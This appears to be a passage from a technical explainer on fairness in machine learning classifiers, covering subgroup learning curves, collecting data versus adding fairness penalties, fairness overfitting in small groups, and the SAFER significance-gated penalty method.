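Here n is the number of training examples from the group and N is the number from all groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly each kind of data reduces errors, and c is the error that remains however much data is added. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) fitted curves with only the first and last terms. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) added the middle term because a group can also benefit from examples from other groups.

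Halving the first term takes 2^(1/p) times as many examples from the group. In curves that Rolf and colleagues fitted, p was 0.47 for photographs of animals, so halving it takes about 4.4 times the data. For skin images of patients aged 55 or over, p was 0.20, so it takes 32 times the data. For women in the census income data, p was only 0.018, and going from 1,000 women to 10,000 would lower their error rate by about 0.3 percentage points. (This reads the paper's fitted coefficients as already squared. Squaring them again, as its formula implies, would put women's error rate near 0.6%, while the rates in Chen and colleagues imply about 7.5%.)

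The curve also shows how to divide a collection budget. If a group makes up 10% of the population, both groups have the same coefficient a, and p is 0.5, overall error is lowest when the small group makes up about 19% of the training data. The larger group already has so many examples that another one adds little. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting, which counts the small group's existing examples more heavily, helped less than a better mix of data. It helped most when a group had very few examples, and it increased the error on book reviews.

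Newer results are mixed on whether a group needs its own examples at all. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text models on data sets of fixed size, varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whatever their share. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included no images from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the earlier training data nor the model's initial performance on that group consistently predicted whether more examples would help.

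Alloula and colleagues found that the number of examples a group needs depended on how far apart the model's internal representations of the two groups were. If a model already represents older and younger patients alike, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. A team could check this before paying for data. However, each model had first trained on a random sample of the original data, so it may already have seen a group whose share in fine-tuning was 0%.

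### Collecting data or adding a penalty

Chen and colleagues divide a group's errors by cause, and each cause has a different remedy.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance: what the model learns depends on which examples it happened to see | Errors fall with more data | Collect more examples |
| Bias: this type of model can't fit the group's pattern | A more flexible model does better | Change the model |
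| Noise: the inputs don't determine the outcome | Errors persist with more data and other models | Measure more inputs |

They would constrain a model for fairness only when it is close to the best possible for its inputs and the team can't measure anything else useful. Otherwise, constraining it gives up accuracy that better data could have provided.

An invented example shows how a learning curve can inform the choice. A comment classifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments in general, but 20% of those about one group, which has 400 acceptable comments in the training data. The team wants a gap of at most 5 points, so it needs the group's false positive rate to fall to 10%. Two curves pass through the current result:

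| Acceptable comments about the group in training | Low floor: 300/√n + 5 | High floor: 160/√n + 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 28% |
| 200 | 26% | 23% |
| 400 (now) | 20% | 20% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 16% |
| 3,600 | 10% | 14.7% |
| Unlimited | 5% | 12% |

To find out which curve applies, the team trains on random subsets of 100 and 200 of its existing comments. It should repeat this many times and use a large test set. With only 80 acceptable comments about the group to test on, the margin of error is about 10 points, more than the 7-point difference between the curves at 100 training comments.

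If the floor is low, the team should collect data. It needs 3,200 more acceptable comments, which means labelling 4,000 if 80% are acceptable, and it can then reach its target without making the classifier worse for anyone. If the floor is high, a gap of 7 points will remain however many comments the team collects, so it should look for better inputs or another type of model, and then consider a penalty. Going from 400 comments to 1,600 is still worthwhile in that case, because it lowers the rate by 4 points and provides four times as many examples for the penalty.

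More training data can narrow one gap between groups without narrowing another in the same model. Using the census income data, Chen and colleagues found that going from 1,000 training records to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. That gap was 6 points with all the data, and a fitted curve put it at about 4 with unlimited data. The gap in false positive rates was 7.8 points with all the data and would stay at about 8 with more.

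Researchers used a model to predict deaths from hospital records. Among cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More records didn't reliably reduce the error rate, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

The error floor is the least reliable part of a fitted curve. For a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, Chen and colleagues estimated a floor close to zero for both books by men and books by women, which would mean that ratings could be predicted almost perfectly from the text. Their direct test is more convincing. They kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that to the full 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

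A small pilot can also lead a team to collect the wrong mix of data. Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used them to choose the mix for a larger data set. On average, the error for the worse-served genre was lower with this mix than with an equal split. But across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A team should repeat the fit on resampled data before it spends its budget.

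### When the gap closes only in training

A fairness penalty can fail on a small group in two ways. The model may memorise the group's few examples, so the measured gap disappears but the model makes the same errors on new examples from the group. Or the gap may never have existed. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments about each of 35 groups, and the training data contain 20 such comments per group. By chance, two or three groups will have a measured rate of 15% or more. A penalty would push the model to correct a difference that doesn't exist, and make it somewhat less accurate.

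Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured the problem on the COMPAS reoffending data, with men and women as the groups. The gap between the groups was larger on new data than in training, especially when there were few training examples. This happened with or without a fairness penalty. Of the three penalties they tried, some slightly reduced the difference between the two gaps, while others increased it, sometimes doubling it.

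They also derived an upper limit on how much a gap in selection rates can grow on new data. Other things being equal, the limit is proportional to

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. With 1,000 examples split equally, this is 0.004. With a split of 950 to 50, it is 0.020, five times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller group. The limit also rises with how closely the model depends on its particular training examples. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that a gap measured in training is a reliable guide only if the model doesn't adapt too closely to the sample and neither group's share becomes vanishingly small.

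When a group has few training examples, much of the improvement from fairness training may not carry over to new data. A simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) included twelve groups with an average of six positive examples each in the training data and a true positive rate 15 points below the reference group's. A plain penalty on the gap cut their average measured gap from 18.5 points to 9.5 in training, but only from 20.0 to 16.3 on new data, so about three-fifths of the apparent improvement was overfitting. The initial measured gaps exceed 15 points partly because chance inflates them in tiny groups.

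Methods that adjust a model's decisions after training can fail in a similar way. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested such adjustments on several models and data sets. They narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 5 points. All five failures on large gaps reversed when the researchers required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on held-out data. The counts are small and include one duplicated evaluation, but they fit the idea that correcting a small, uncertain gap often means acting on noise.

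### Penalising only the gaps the data support

Misherghi and Greenspan decided by hand which gaps had enough evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds that decision into training with a method called SAFER, which works as follows for a gap in true positive rates.

1. For each group, count the true positives among its positive examples, and do the same for everyone else. The counts are smoothed, so that a slight change in the model changes them slightly.
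2. Compute a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the counts fit two separate rates than a single shared one.
3. Use that ratio to calculate how large a gap chance could plausibly produce in a group of this size.
4. Penalise only the part of the measured gap above that limit, and average over the groups. Within each training step the limit stays fixed, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making its results look more uncertain.
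5. Add a very small penalty on every group's gap, which keeps training moving when a gap gets close to its limit.

The paper tested how group size affects the decision using simulated groups with a true positive rate of 70% and a large reference group with a rate of 85%. The table's middle columns are approximate calculations for a measured gap of exactly 15 points, and the last column gives the paper's results.

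| Positive examples in the group | Limit for chance gaps | Part of a 15-point gap penalised | Groups whose gap was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 points | None | 9% |
| 30 | 16 points | None | 52% |
| 80 | 10 points | 5 points | 85% |
| 120 | 8 points | 7 points | 95% |

The same true gap therefore counts as evidence in about one in eleven groups with 5 positives, about half of groups with 30, and nearly all groups with 120. In groups with 30 positives, it counts when the measured gap happens to exceed 16 points.

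SAFER's clearest benefit is that it avoids making predictions worse when the data don't support a gap. On 500 German credit records divided into about 32 overlapping groups, almost no gap was significant. SAFER kept the prediction loss at about 0.53 even under a fairly heavy penalty. Without its significance test, the loss rose to 0.69, about what a model would get by predicting a 50% chance for everyone.

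The case for the significance test is weaker where some gaps are real. Across five data sets, SAFER had the lowest prediction loss of the methods that at least halved the average significant gap. But removing the test made no difference on the COMPAS data, and on census income data it mattered only under heavier penalties. Much of SAFER's advantage on those two data sets came from the smoothed counts. The measure of success also favours SAFER because it scores any gap that isn't significant as zero. It therefore can't show whether SAFER neglected a small group.

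### The objection from small groups

SAFER withholds most of its protection where data are scarce, though the smallest groups often need it most. According to the paper, a real gap in a small group can remain too uncertain to count, and SAFER then withholds the correction that would reduce it. Even a group with hundreds of positives can be too small, because a test needs nearly 600 to reliably detect a 5-point gap.

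In the simulation with about six positives per group, SAFER cut the average gap on new data from 20.0 points to 12.9, compared with 16.3 for the plain penalty at a similar prediction loss. The smallest groups did better under SAFER even though it mostly ignored them. This seems to answer the objection only for small groups that share a problem with larger ones. The simulation gave every disadvantaged group the same problem, so a correction learned from the large groups also worked for the small ones. A small group with a problem of its own, such as a dialect that no other group speaks, would not benefit in this way.

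Including every small group in the objective protects those groups less than it appears to, because most of the plain penalty's improvement disappeared on new data. A team that does this can report narrower gaps in training without treating people in those groups much better.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved and publishing their raw gaps, intervals and counts. The team can then collect more data, combine similar groups, or look for other evidence of harm, such as which features the model uses and how the institution has treated the group before. It can also relax the significance level, which protects smaller groups but sacrifices some accuracy. For a group with 30 positives, moving from the 5% level to the 20% level lowers the limit from about 16 points to 11, so the penalty would cover 4 points of a 15-point gap. However, about one group in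 five with no true gap would cross the limit, instead of one in twenty. That trade-off seems acceptable for the few groups listed because of history or expected use, but not for hundreds of groups found by a search.
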